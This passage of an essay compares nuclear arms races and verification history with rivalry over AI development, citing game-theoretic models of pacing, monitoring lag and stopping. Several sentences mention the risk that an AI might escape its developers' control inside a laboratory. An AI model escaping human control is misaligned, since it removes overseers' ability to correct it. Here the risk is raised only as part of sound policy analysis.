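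*Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's memorandum to Truman, records that all five commissioners accepted the same technical premises but split three to two on what to do. They agreed that a single bomb would be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, that the radioactivity from perhaps ten of them might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, and that the Soviet Union could probably build one as quickly as the United States. Three commissioners advised against developing the bomb at that time. The other two, Strauss and Gordon Dean, wanted to approach Moscow in secret about controls and to build the bomb if that failed.

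The scientists had called the bomb a potential weapon of genocide because it could destroy so much at once. Dean saw that destructive power as an argument for building it, because it might deter an enemy. If a "single weapon in our stockpile could obliterate Moscow", he wrote, the Soviet Union might put off a war. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, worried that building the bomb would add to Americans' "already serious over-valuation" of atomic weapons.

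At the end of January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. It is hard to say how much the bomb's claimed power influenced him, because fear that the Soviet Union would build one anyway might have been enough. That fear was justified, because Soviet physicists had been studying the feasibility of a hydrogen bomb since at least June 1948, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. Nobody tested whether Moscow would have accepted the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed.

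The case involves two kinds of danger. A bomb that can destroy Moscow is dangerous to Moscow and useful to Washington, so agreeing on its power gives each side a reason to want it. Radioactivity that spreads around the world also harms the country that uses the bomb. Only this second kind fits the shared hazard in the race models, and the commissioners knew least about it. When they wrote to Truman, they were still hoping for a tentative answer on radioactivity.

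Even agreement about the Super would not have ended the arms race. In the same report, the scientists recommended more work on battlefield atomic weapons and urgent studies of how to produce more bomb material. They also relied on the existing stockpile to deter a Soviet Super.

### The same problem with AI

Warnings about AI combine two sorts of danger. An AI that its developers cannot control threatens everyone, including them, while one they can control might give their country an enormous advantage. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied by pointing to Alibaba's investment plans and warning that a moratorium would hand "an enormous advantage to China".

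In their model, a warning with both messages could backfire. Suppose two evenly matched states put the cost of a catastrophe at 1 and the winner's advantage at 0.7, with *σ* at 0.1. A mutual pause is then stable. A report then persuades both states that a catastrophe would cost 1.5, but also that the winner would take everything, which raises the advantage to 1. The threshold for a stable pause rises from 0.8 to 1.6, so both states race even though they fear a catastrophe more than before. Proof that superintelligence can be built could also make a pause unstable. With a catastrophe still at 1.5 and the winner taking everything, a pause is stable when *σ* is 0.2 but not when it is 0.1.

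Critics of the race argument have therefore questioned the benefits of winning as well as stressing the danger. Roussel and colleagues cite Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who question whether winning would bring a decisive advantage, and Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who argue that a race is self-defeating because it makes both a great-power war and a loss of control more likely. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right, the winner's advantage is smaller than governments assume, and governments would not have to consider the technology as dangerous for a pause to be stable.

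Who gives the warning also matters. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention to slow AI would mainly protect the leading companies' profits. A rival government could be just as suspicious of a warning from the leading country, since a general slowdown might preserve its lead. A joint study would be harder to dismiss as a trick, because the rival's own scientists would have worked on it. But the scientists could hardly explain why an AI might escape control without also explaining how capable it would be.

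## Seeing in time whether the rival has slowed down

Suppose two governments complete a joint study and agree that racing is too dangerous. Six months later, each will want to know whether the other's laboratories have slowed down. They can't learn this from their earlier estimate, so the monitoring lag matters, which is the time between one side's action and the other side's discovery of it.

### How long a lag pacing can survive

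In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag to their model of pacing. A developer's new capability stays inside its laboratory for *L* units of time before it earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival. Both developers start out pacing, and each continues until it sees the other breach the agreement, then races for good.

A developer that cheats can race for *L* units of time before its rival reacts, which gives it a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*), where *g* is the speed at which safety improves. The rival then races too, but no faster than the cheat, so it never closes the gap. The cheat earns extra profits until a disaster ends them.

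The numbers from the earlier example (*α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9) show when this pays. Pacing forever is worth 0.400 times the initial profit rate. With these numbers, the formula for the value of cheating simplifies to

0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4*L*).

Cheating is worth less than pacing if the rival notices at once (0.345) and more if the rival never notices (0.417). Cheating and pacing are worth the same when the rival takes 0.61 units of time to notice, a lag that Fudenberg and Koh call *L\**. Pacing can last if the lag is no longer than *L\** and collapses if it is longer. If one unit of time is a decade, *L\** is about six years. The table repeats the calculation for other hazards.

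| Hazard per decade | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 45% | 11 months |
| 0.7 | 50% | 2.0 years |
| 0.8 | 55% | 3.5 years |
| 0.9 | 59% | 6.1 years |
| 0.95 | 61% | 8.7 years |
| 1 or more | 63% or more | Any lag |

In the last row, the added risk of getting ahead of safety outweighs the profit, so a developer would keep pacing even if nobody could detect that it had stopped. Below a hazard of 0.5, pacing cannot last however good the monitoring is. Between these limits, agreement about danger can make up for poor monitoring. A joint study that moved both sides' hazard estimates from 0.6 to 0.9 would make the tolerable detection lag seven times as long.

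The six-year figure assumes that profits grow by about 10% a year when both developers race. If profits, risk and impatience all ran ten times as fast, *L\** would be about seven months. The model also assumes that hidden capability is useless. A government could use a secret system to break codes or plan operations long before anyone else saw it, which would make cheating more tempting. A dangerous system could also escape control inside the laboratory, though, and a government that feared this would have less reason to cheat.

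Even instant detection doesn't guarantee restraint, because each developer must still expect the other to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could shorten the delay in detection by committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator working inside the company.

### Stopping for good

Their July 2026 paper, *Racing to Ruin*, models the race under different rules. Both developers advance at the same speed, and each decides only when to stop for good. Risk comes from pushing the technology forward, so it ends when the last developer stops.

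Fudenberg and Koh find that when each developer sees immediately that the other has stopped, the technology goes no further than the point at which a developer would stop even if it expected its rival to stand still. Before that point, advancing adds to a developer's profits faster than it adds to the risk of disaster. If advancing while its rival stands still would raise a developer's profits by 5% a year, for example, the developer reaches that point when the risk reaches about 5% a year.

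Suppose both developers have reached this point and A stops. By the definition of the ceiling, B then prefers to stop too. A can work this out in advance, so it can stop without any promise from B, as long as it knows that B will see that it has stopped and act sensibly.

A delay weakens this reasoning. Until B learns that A has stopped, B keeps advancing, so A's profits shrink and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, stopping first isn't worth it, and both developers may race until a disaster occurs. That is the worst of several possible outcomes, and there can still be others in which both stop.

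How long news of a slowdown can take to reach the rival before endless racing becomes possible depends heavily on the developers' patience. In the paper's numerical example, a race lasts one unit of time on average before it ends in disaster, and endless racing becomes possible only if the news takes more than 15 units on average to arrive. The limit is this high because a safe future is worth 10 times the current profit rate and endless racing only 1.18 times, so even a small chance that the rival notices in time justifies stopping. If the developers discounted the future ten times as heavily, the limit would be 1.5 units.

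If news arrives faster than this, the developers in the example always stop eventually, but they may overshoot the ceiling because each would rather stop second. Once news is fast, halving the delay roughly halves the possible overshoot.

Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that the ceiling applies only if stopping is permanent. If a developer can resume, rivals can use the threat of resuming to keep a race going or to stop it earlier. A government that paused AI development could presumably restart it, so the result probably overstates how powerful observation would be between states.

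### When faster news makes restraint harder

So far, each developer has known that the other would respond sensibly. *Racing to Ruin* also considers rivals that might never stop, whatever they see. A government might fear this if its rival seems to think victory is worth any risk. In this model, trust is the probability that the rival is the kind that would stop.

Developers can both stop on a date they expect each other to keep, or one can stop first and hope the other follows when the news arrives. The table uses the paper's example and assumes each developer sees a 1-in-12 chance that its rival is willing to stop. It gives the value of three choices as multiples of the current profit rate. Racing forever is worth 1.18 whatever the delay.

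| Average delay before news arrives | Stop on the expected date | Race on until the rival has visibly stopped | Stop first against a rival that is waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 |

When the monitoring delay is 4, stopping on the agreed date is better than waiting for proof that the rival has stopped, so two willing developers can stop together. When the delay falls to 1, waiting becomes better, because the proof will arrive soon and racing in the meantime does little harm. Each developer then waits for the other, and neither stops first, because stopping first is worth 1.07 and racing is worth 1.18. The technology advances until disaster, even though monitoring has improved. Stopping first becomes better than racing only when the delay falls to about 0.56.

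In this example, an average delay between about 0.56 and 2.3 is therefore worse than a longer one. The paper calls transparency double-edged for this reason. More trust would help in all these cases. If the odds that the rival is willing are twice what stopping first requires, the chance that two willing developers race forever is at most a quarter. If each thinks the chance of a willing rival is below about 5%, they race forever, however quickly each would learn that the other had stopped.

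The probabilities are low because the developers in the example are patient and value a safe future highly. Less patient developers would need more trust. The trap is easy to recognise outside the model, where a government with excellent satellites has a ready excuse to wait until it sees the other side slow down before doing so itself.

### The Geneva experts of 1958

In the 1950s the nuclear powers tried to settle how well they could monitor each other before agreeing to a test ban. Fallout had made testing unpopular, especially after an American explosion in 1954 contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. By 1957 both superpowers were willing to discuss a ban, but Moscow had long wanted it to come before monitoring, and Washington wanted the reverse.

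They agreed to ask their scientists. Delegations from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 for what became known as the Conference of Experts. They quickly agreed that explosions in the air or the sea were fairly easy to detect. Underground explosions were harder, because from a distance a small one can look like an earthquake. As Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out, the scientists had data from just one underground nuclear test, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada called Rainier. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.)

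The experts planned to tell explosions from earthquakes by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, while an earthquake should first pull it down at some. They wanted clear signals at five or more stations, which meant building many. American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of one-kiloton events would take about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110.

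The British delegation suggested a compromise, and both sides accepted it. A network of 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships would identify 90% of events as large as a five-kiloton explosion. Between 20 and 100 events a year would remain unexplained, and inspectors might have to visit the sites.

The Soviet scientists at first presented detection as easy, but they gave up some of their positions when they saw evidence. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, published by the CIA, three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of past tests and showed that instruments would detect sound waves only at much shorter ranges than Soviet theory predicted. The Soviet side accepted their conclusion with minor changes. It also accepted foreign observers on sampling flights over Soviet territory, 15 to 20 control posts inside the country, and inspection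 in principle.

The conference also changed Western views of Soviet intentions. Many American delegates had arrived expecting Moscow to seek a weak system that it could evade. Scoville noticed that the Soviet delegation instead pressed for a system sensitive enough to catch explosions as small as one kiloton, and he concluded that Moscow had no present plan to test in secret. The inference was reasonable, and joint technical work may often be useful in this way, but the Soviet position gave him no evidence of what Moscow would do three years later.

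Eisenhower welcomed the experts' finding as "a most important conclusion", especially because Soviet experts agreed with it. He offered to negotiate a ban and to stop testing for a year once talks began. Both governments asked the United Nations to circulate the report, which appeared in French as the UN Security Council's *Rapport de la conférence d'experts* (1958). Although the estimate was by then fully shared, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all carried out extensive series of tests in the two months before the talks opened on 31 October.

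### New data reopen the estimate

Some of those American tests were underground, and they undid the agreement. On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the detection network looked able to identify 90% of events only at about 20 kilotons, rather than the five the experts had estimated. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year might be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, compared with the experts' estimate of 20 to 100. The new evidence came mainly from two explosions.

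The second setback was a calculation by Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND. He found that a country could weaken a bomb's signal by a factor of up to 300 by exploding it inside a huge underground cavity, a trick known as decoupling. An American panel put the likely factor at about ten. Latter and the physicist Hans Bethe presented the theory to Soviet scientists late in 1959. Bethe later wrote that "the Russians seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole". Soviet representatives had already asked why a country that was serious about a ban would spend time and money on ways to cheat.

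The Soviet side first refused to consider the new data because the instruments were not the ones the experts had specified. This objection was weak, but the Soviet side also raised better ones. Fewer than thirty stations had the calibration needed to measure the two main explosions properly, and the American averages included stations at distances where signals are naturally faint. A second group of scientists could not agree on a joint statement and attached separate reports from the Soviet, British and American delegations.

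Both sides had worked out the 1958 estimate together. One government had produced the revision from its own tests, and the revision favoured the position that government had argued in Geneva. Richards and Zavales compare Romney's figures with later ones and show that the revision was badly wrong.

| Question | American figure in 1959 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, worldwide | About 20,000 | About 7,500 |
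| Smallest magnitude a dense global network could reliably detect | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
| Earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that could pass for a five-kiloton explosion | 100 to 500 | About zero |
| Size of an explosion of magnitude 4.75 | 19 kilotons | 10 kilotons in Nevada, 2.5 at the main Soviet test site |

The last two findings owe much to better methods. Seismologists noticed in the early 1960s that earthquakes send much stronger waves along the earth's surface than explosions do, but they did not turn this into a reliable test until after the negotiations had ended. The method of first movements, which the experts had relied on, proved very unreliable because background noise often hides the start of the signal. The experts of 1958 were therefore closer to the truth than Romney, but partly by luck. Their finding rested on one explosion and was very unlikely to hold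 up after the next few, and the two sides had made no plan for revising it together.

### A ban that stopped at the surface

The negotiators spent the next four years haggling over inspections. The Americans asked for 20 a year on Soviet territory and came down to between eight and ten. The Soviets offered three, withdrew the offer, then offered two or three. The Americans wanted to use technical criteria to choose which events inspectors would visit, while the Soviets saw the number as a political matter and feared that inspectors would spy.

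The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped nuclear testing without a treaty. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with its most extensive series yet, and it had obviously been preparing for some time. An American panel led by Bethe concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research during the pause. The United States had not let its weapons laboratories buy cable, in case the purchase looked like a plan to resume. It carried out a small underground test two weeks after the Soviet resumption but did not test in the atmosphere until the following April.

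This is close to what happens in the model with a lag. American instruments could detect a Soviet explosion within hours, but no one detected the preparations, so the Soviet Union gained a head start of several months by preparing in secret. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two sides had never agreed to stop research.

In the summer of 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not provide for inspections, because each government trusted its own instruments to detect such tests. It allowed underground tests as long as the debris stayed within the testing country's borders. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Fallout dropped sharply, but the treaty had little effect on the development of weapons.

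Richards and Zavales believe that doubts about detection did much to prevent a complete ban in 1963, when President Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate and wanted more. But the doubts were also useful to people who wanted to keep testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, made an extensive underground programme a condition of their support for the treaty, and Kennedy agreed. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a ban as well as the United States had wanted to in 1963, yet serious multilateral negotiations on a complete ban did not begin until 1994. Poor monitoring may well explain why the 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, but it can't explain why there was still no complete ban 30 years later.

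### Calibrating each other's test sites

Later cooperation dealt with the narrower problem of estimating the size of nuclear tests. A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, and each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from their seismic magnitude. But the same explosion produces a stronger signal at the main Soviet site than in Nevada because the rock is different. According to the formulas that Richards and Zavales quote, an analyst using the Nevada formula would estimate a 150-kiloton Soviet test at about 470 kilotons.

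American analysts knew they had to correct for this, but they disagreed about how much. During the Reagan administration the treaty was "mired in arguments over Soviet cheating" in the Senate, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing*. In 1988 the two governments ran the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American scientists measured an explosion at the Soviet site and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada. The treaty came into force two years later.

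The experiment gave both governments data they had collected themselves on the other side's territory, which the experts of 1958 had lacked. It probably helped to end the quarrel, though relations had been improving quickly and the quarrel might have ended anyway. Testing continued, and the experiment only let each side check that the other was respecting a limit.

Small nuclear explosions remain difficult to detect. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment to allegations that China is secretly carrying out decoupled tests. The argument over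 Latter's big hole, once about the Soviet Union, is now about China. Nobody has publicly confirmed the accusation against China, which Rombach and Wirth (2026) also examine in *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*.

### Watching from orbit

Satellites raised fewer political problems than inspectors because they needed no one's permission. Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues in *Cold War in Space* that American and Soviet spy satellites ended the early Cold War's shortage of intelligence. When the two countries froze the number of their missile launchers in 1972, each relied on its own satellites to check the other's compliance, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

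The best statistical evidence on the effects of satellites concerns fighting. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) studied pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 and found that serious militarised disputes, meaning those with many casualties, were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites. The effect was especially strong when both had them. In an essay for the Lowy Institute, they add that the finding holds after accounting for the states' power, the distance between them, their alliances and any continuing rivalry.

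They explain it by the openness of this kind of spying. A spy who finds a weakness in an enemy's defences has to keep it secret, because the enemy would repair it, so the discovery is most useful in a surprise attack. A satellite still works when everyone knows it is there. A government planning an attack knows that the other side will probably see its troops gathering. The other side knows this too, so it has less reason to strike first out of fear. The satellites therefore make each side's exposure common knowledge.

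The study can't fully separate the effect of satellites from other differences between the countries that own them and those that don't. For most of the period, few countries had satellites, and those that did were mostly rich and powerful. Several also had nuclear weapons, which give both sides a strong reason to avoid a major war. States may also launch satellites when they can already afford strong defences. The large number of peaceful pairs in the data does not remove this problem, because the same few owners appear in many of them.

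The study also measures fighting, but two countries can race for decades without fighting. The United States and the Soviet Union both had reconnaissance satellites from the early 1960s and still built thousands of new weapons. Satellites worked well for checking limits on launchers, because a missile silo is large and takes many months to build, so the other side could see it well before it was finished. But satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, and after the 1972 freeze on launchers both countries kept adding warheads to the missiles they already had.

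## Why rivals hide or misstate their strength

A state can use satellites to count a rival's missile silos without its consent, but estimates of the rival's war plans, the skill of its scientists and its laboratory results depend largely on what the rival discloses. Governments often have reasons to mislead. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force to make Washington cautious, and other leaders have hidden strength to win by surprise or weakness to avoid an attack.

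### Reasons to bluff and reasons to hide

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states that know war is expensive do not settle beforehand. Suppose two states dispute something worth $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both think the odds are even, each expects $30 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than $30. If each is sure it would win, each expects $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Sharing their secrets should remove the disagreement, because two perfectly rational governments with the same facts would reach the same estimate of the odds. Real governments may still disagree, as the Team B exercise showed, but they would have less to disagree about.

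Fearon argues that each side wants a good bargain as well as peace, and a state that looks stronger than it is can demand more. In his model, one state can announce how hard it would fight before the other decides how much to take. If announcements carry no penalty, even a weak state will make whichever announcement leads the other to take least. The other state knows this, so it learns nothing. Statements that carry no penalty and cannot be checked are called cheap talk.

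The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 shows why a state might conceal its strength. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan even odds if it attacked immediately. Japan had excellent intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. If Russia had known about that improvement, it might have compromised over Korea and Manchuria. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese announcements, and Japan would have reduced its chances by explaining how it planned to win.

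A government can make its claims more believable by making sacrifices to back them up. Fearon lists five common ways to do this, including signing alliances, mobilising troops and building weapons. Building weapons is an awkward method, because a government may have to arm to prove that it could. *Arms Races and Negotiations*, discussed below, mentions an earlier model by Andrew Kydd in which a state's first armaments also reveal what sort of state it is.

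Words alone may have some effect. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, finds that an adversary's cheap talk can change beliefs about its intentions when a threatened state can respond by arming or finding new allies. A hostile statement can then provoke a reaction that hurts the government making it, so governments have a reason not to make one lightly. According to *War Is in the Error Term*, the conditions Fearon identifies are necessary but not sufficient for war, so they cannot explain why one dispute leads to war and a similar one does not.

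### Talk between states that fear each other

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that a little uncertainty about motives makes it quite possible for two states in a stag hunt to fail to cooperate even if they can talk, which Fearon thought far-fetched. It also shows that talk can help, though not in the obvious way.

Suppose two governments are each deciding whether to build a new weapon. Each knows its own cost of building, including political and moral costs, but not its rival's. A government loses 10 if only its rival builds, and gains 0.4 minus its cost if only it builds. Costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. The 5% of governments with costs below 0.4 build whatever their rival does. The other 95% would rather neither side built, but would build if they were sure their rival was building.

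If a government thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will build, it builds when

its cost < 10 × *p* + 0.4 × (1 − *p*).

When a government has a 5% chance of facing a rival that always builds, it builds too if its cost is below 0.88, and 11% of governments have costs that low. An 11% chance that the rival builds is enough to make 18% of governments build, and the same reasoning raises the share to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%. Both governments are therefore certain to build, although there is a 90% chance that both would have preferred mutual restraint.

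The fear spreads because at every step there are enough governments with slightly higher costs to become afraid too. It can die out if most governments have high costs. It also almost never spreads if both sides know one government's true cost and always-builders are rare. This is a strong argument for shared estimates of intentions, since an estimate covering only one of the rivals can be enough to stop the fear from spreading.

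Simply asking each government about its intentions doesn't work. Every government wants its rival to hold back, so all of them have a reason to call themselves doves. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which some governments nevertheless call themselves hawks:

- Governments with the lowest costs say "dove" and then build.
- Governments with the highest costs also say "dove", and hold back if the rival says "dove" too.
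- Governments in the middle say "hawk". If the rival also says "hawk", both hold back. If the rival says "dove", both build.

Governments between the very aggressive and the fairly peaceful care most about doing the same as their rival, and calling themselves hawks guarantees that they will. This makes an arms race more likely, but they never face an armed rival unarmed. Their honesty also helps the others, because the governments that still call themselves doves are then either very aggressive or fairly peaceful, with none in between to spread fear. The peaceful ones can trust a dovish message as long as the aggressive ones are rare.

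The table applies the paper's equations to this example, varying the share of governments that always build. Without talk, both sides build in every case.

| Governments that always build | Neither side builds | Only one side builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 24% | 32% |
| 0.5% | 73% | 19% | 9% |
| 0.05% | 90% | 8% | 2% |

Talk can therefore prevent most arms races between states that mainly fear each other, but in this example restraint is nearly certain only if always-builders are very rare. In every equilibrium where a race is not certain, some peaceful governments get cheated, because an aggressive government will not identify itself. The model also does not guarantee that talk will help. There is always another equilibrium in which both sides ignore each other's messages, and a third in which restraint succeeds only about half the time, however rare the always-builders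 are.

### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) reaches a very different result about openness by changing what the rival might do. In its model, a big power with advanced weapons faces a small power without them. The small power can invest in a secret weapons programme, which may fail, and can admit or refuse inspectors who never make mistakes. The big power then decides whether to attack. It may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always attacks, or an opportunist that attacks only if it believes the small power is unarmed.

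If the big power can see everything, an unarmed small power is exposed to opportunists, so it tries to arm. Without inspections, an opportunist has to guess whether the small power has weapons. That doubt protects the small power even when it has none, so it has less reason to buy them. The paper calls this deterrence by doubt.

A small power that does have weapons also keeps quiet, because disclosing them might provoke the big power to attack. There is a small chance that the small power's leader is "crazy", meaning someone who might share the weapons with terrorists. Such a leader gains more from possessing them, so the big power would see a sudden disclosure as a sign that the leader is crazy.

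In an invented example, a weapons programme succeeds half the time and one leader in ten is crazy. The big power's gain from attacking is equally likely to be anything from −4 to 4. It loses 4 from attacking an armed country. If it leaves an armed country alone, it loses 1 when that country's leader is normal and 6 when he is crazy. The small power loses 1.2 times as much in an attack as its weapons would save it, and the programme costs 40% of what the weapons would be expected to save if an attack were certain.

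| | Small power tries to arm | Small power is armed | Big power attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors reveal everything | 100% | 50% | 34% |
| Inspectors reveal nothing | 70% | 35% | 40% |

Doubt reduces arming here but makes an attack more likely, since an opportunist who would have left a visibly armed country alone sometimes wrongly guesses that it is unarmed. The result also depends on what the weapons programme costs. If it cost less than 34% of what the weapons would save, the small power would always invest, so doubt would not reduce arming. If it cost more than 45%, a normal leader would have no need to arm even if others could see whether the country had weapons, and openness would be safer. Baliga and Sjöström say the usual case for inspections is correct in that range.

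The two papers reach different conclusions about openness mainly because they assume different rivals. In the 2004 model, a government that learns its rival is unarmed and peaceful has, with rare exceptions, every reason to hold back. In the 2008 model, learning this may lead it to attack. A government deciding whether to disclose weakness therefore has to judge whether its rival is afraid of it or waiting for a chance to attack, and a rival waiting to attack would pretend to be afraid. It may also face both kinds of rival at once. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* considers a country with one adversary that would attack if the country looked weak and another that would attack if it seemed to be growing strong.

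In the 2008 model, the big power can attack but cannot build more weapons, which leaves out an important feature of arms races. When Khrushchev left Americans in doubt about his missiles, they built more of their own. Such doubt can speed up a race even when it saves one side the cost of arming.

### Inspections that help an attacker

Inspectors could check a state's claims about its strength, but the state might refuse to let them in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) treats arming as the same puzzle that Fearon saw in war, since two states could agree on the result of an arms race and save the money. It argues that the main obstacle to such an agreement is monitoring, which must reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the inspected state is easier to defeat.

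Suppose that one state has promised not to arm, and the rewards for keeping its promise are worth 20. New weapons would be worth 50 more to it than getting caught. An attempt to build them costs 1 and has a 20% chance of succeeding before the rival can react. Cheating is then worth 0.2 × 50 − 1, or 9. The cheat loses its rewards if the attempt succeeds, because the weapons then become public, or if monitors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. If they detect a share *m* of these attempts, its expected loss is

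(0.2 + 0.8 × *m*) × 20.

This outweighs the benefit if monitors detect at least 31% of attempts. If a quicker programme had a 40% chance of success, monitors would have to detect at least 92%.

Access also has an upper limit, beyond which the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather attack or build its own weapons than keep the agreement. If that limit came at a detection rate of 60%, the two states could agree to ban the slow programme but not the quick one. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat.

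Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian products, and for states that keep other secrets in the same places. Warships should therefore be easier to limit than cyber weapons. The great powers did limit large warships between the world wars, because spies and newspapers could follow a battleship's construction for years. They did not limit aircraft or armies. France wanted inspections, but Britain feared they would reveal how little it had stockpiled, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain was hiding this partly from France, a friendly country relying on a British promise of help against Germany.

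Iraq under Saddam Hussein is harder to interpret because it had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Baliga and Sjöström present this as deterrence by doubt. Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons, but he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack.

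Coe and Vaynman think Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspections mainly to protect himself. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Almost every visit Iraq obstructed was to a presidential palace or a site belonging to the office that both concealed weapons work and guarded Saddam. This supports their explanation, though he could have had another motive as well. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

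Careful design can sometimes ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty instead provided for permanent monitoring of a single Soviet factory, where a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the others.

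The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. They find the trade-off in parts of each race and cannot show that a deal would otherwise have followed, so this does not show that the trade-off caused all of that spending. They also argue that domestic opposition to arms control mostly results from the trade-off. That seems to oversimplify the test-ban debate, in which the Joint Chiefs wanted underground tests to continue for their own sake.

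### Soviet figures in the SALT talks

When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1969, only the American side supplied numbers. In a transcript from the National Security Archive, a participant, apparently a Soviet diplomat, recalls that his side never mentioned a figure for its own nuclear weapons. The Soviets waited for the American figure and said yes or no, or sometimes added or subtracted a little. Even the names of the weapons were American, and he says he did not learn what one of the names meant until the last moment.

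Bargaining theory explains only part of this behaviour. Moscow might have wanted to avoid confirming what American satellites could see, but leaving its own diplomats uninformed also reflects a habit of secrecy. The first agreement did not need Soviet figures, because it froze launchers that each side could count from orbit. The talks also did little to slow construction. *Russian Life* (2007) reports that Soviet ICBMs rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks. The *Special SALT Brief* (1972) notes that an American programme to put several warheads on each missile would raise the number of Minuteman warheads from about 1,100 to about 2,100.

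The second round, SALT II, set equal ceilings, so both governments had to agree on their starting numbers. At Vladivostok in 1974 they agreed to a ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers each, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The treaty they signed in June 1979, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, would have lowered the ceiling to 2,250 from 1981. In an agreed data base that accompanied the treaty, the Soviet Union finally stated its own total of 2,504 launchers and bombers, compared with 2,283 for the United States.

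The United States probably learned little from the figures. They were useful because neither government could later dispute the starting point, and they showed that the Soviet Union would have to give up about 250 launchers or bombers. It never had to, because the United States did not ratify the treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Presidents Carter and Reagan still agreed to observe its limits as long as Moscow did. The treaty may have restrained later growth, but the data mattered only as part of a bargain over limits. Such sharing can also end abruptly. In 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the data exchanges and inspections of a later treaty, New START, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

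### British and German battleships

Britain and Germany discussed a similar exchange before the First World War. In 1909 the British Admiralty feared that Germany was secretly building ahead of its published programme and might have 17 dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the time, by the spring of 1912. The German government truthfully told London that it would not have even 13 until the end of that year, but British ministers could not verify this, and Britain ordered eight new ships.

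Over the next two years the governments discussed exchanging details of new warships and letting naval attachés visit each other's shipyards. They had not agreed on terms when a crisis over Morocco damaged relations in the summer of 1911, and the exchange never began. An earlier exchange might have prevented the panic of 1909 and perhaps the construction of some of the eight ships. It could hardly have ended the race, because Germany set the size of its fleet in published laws and Britain was determined to stay ahead.

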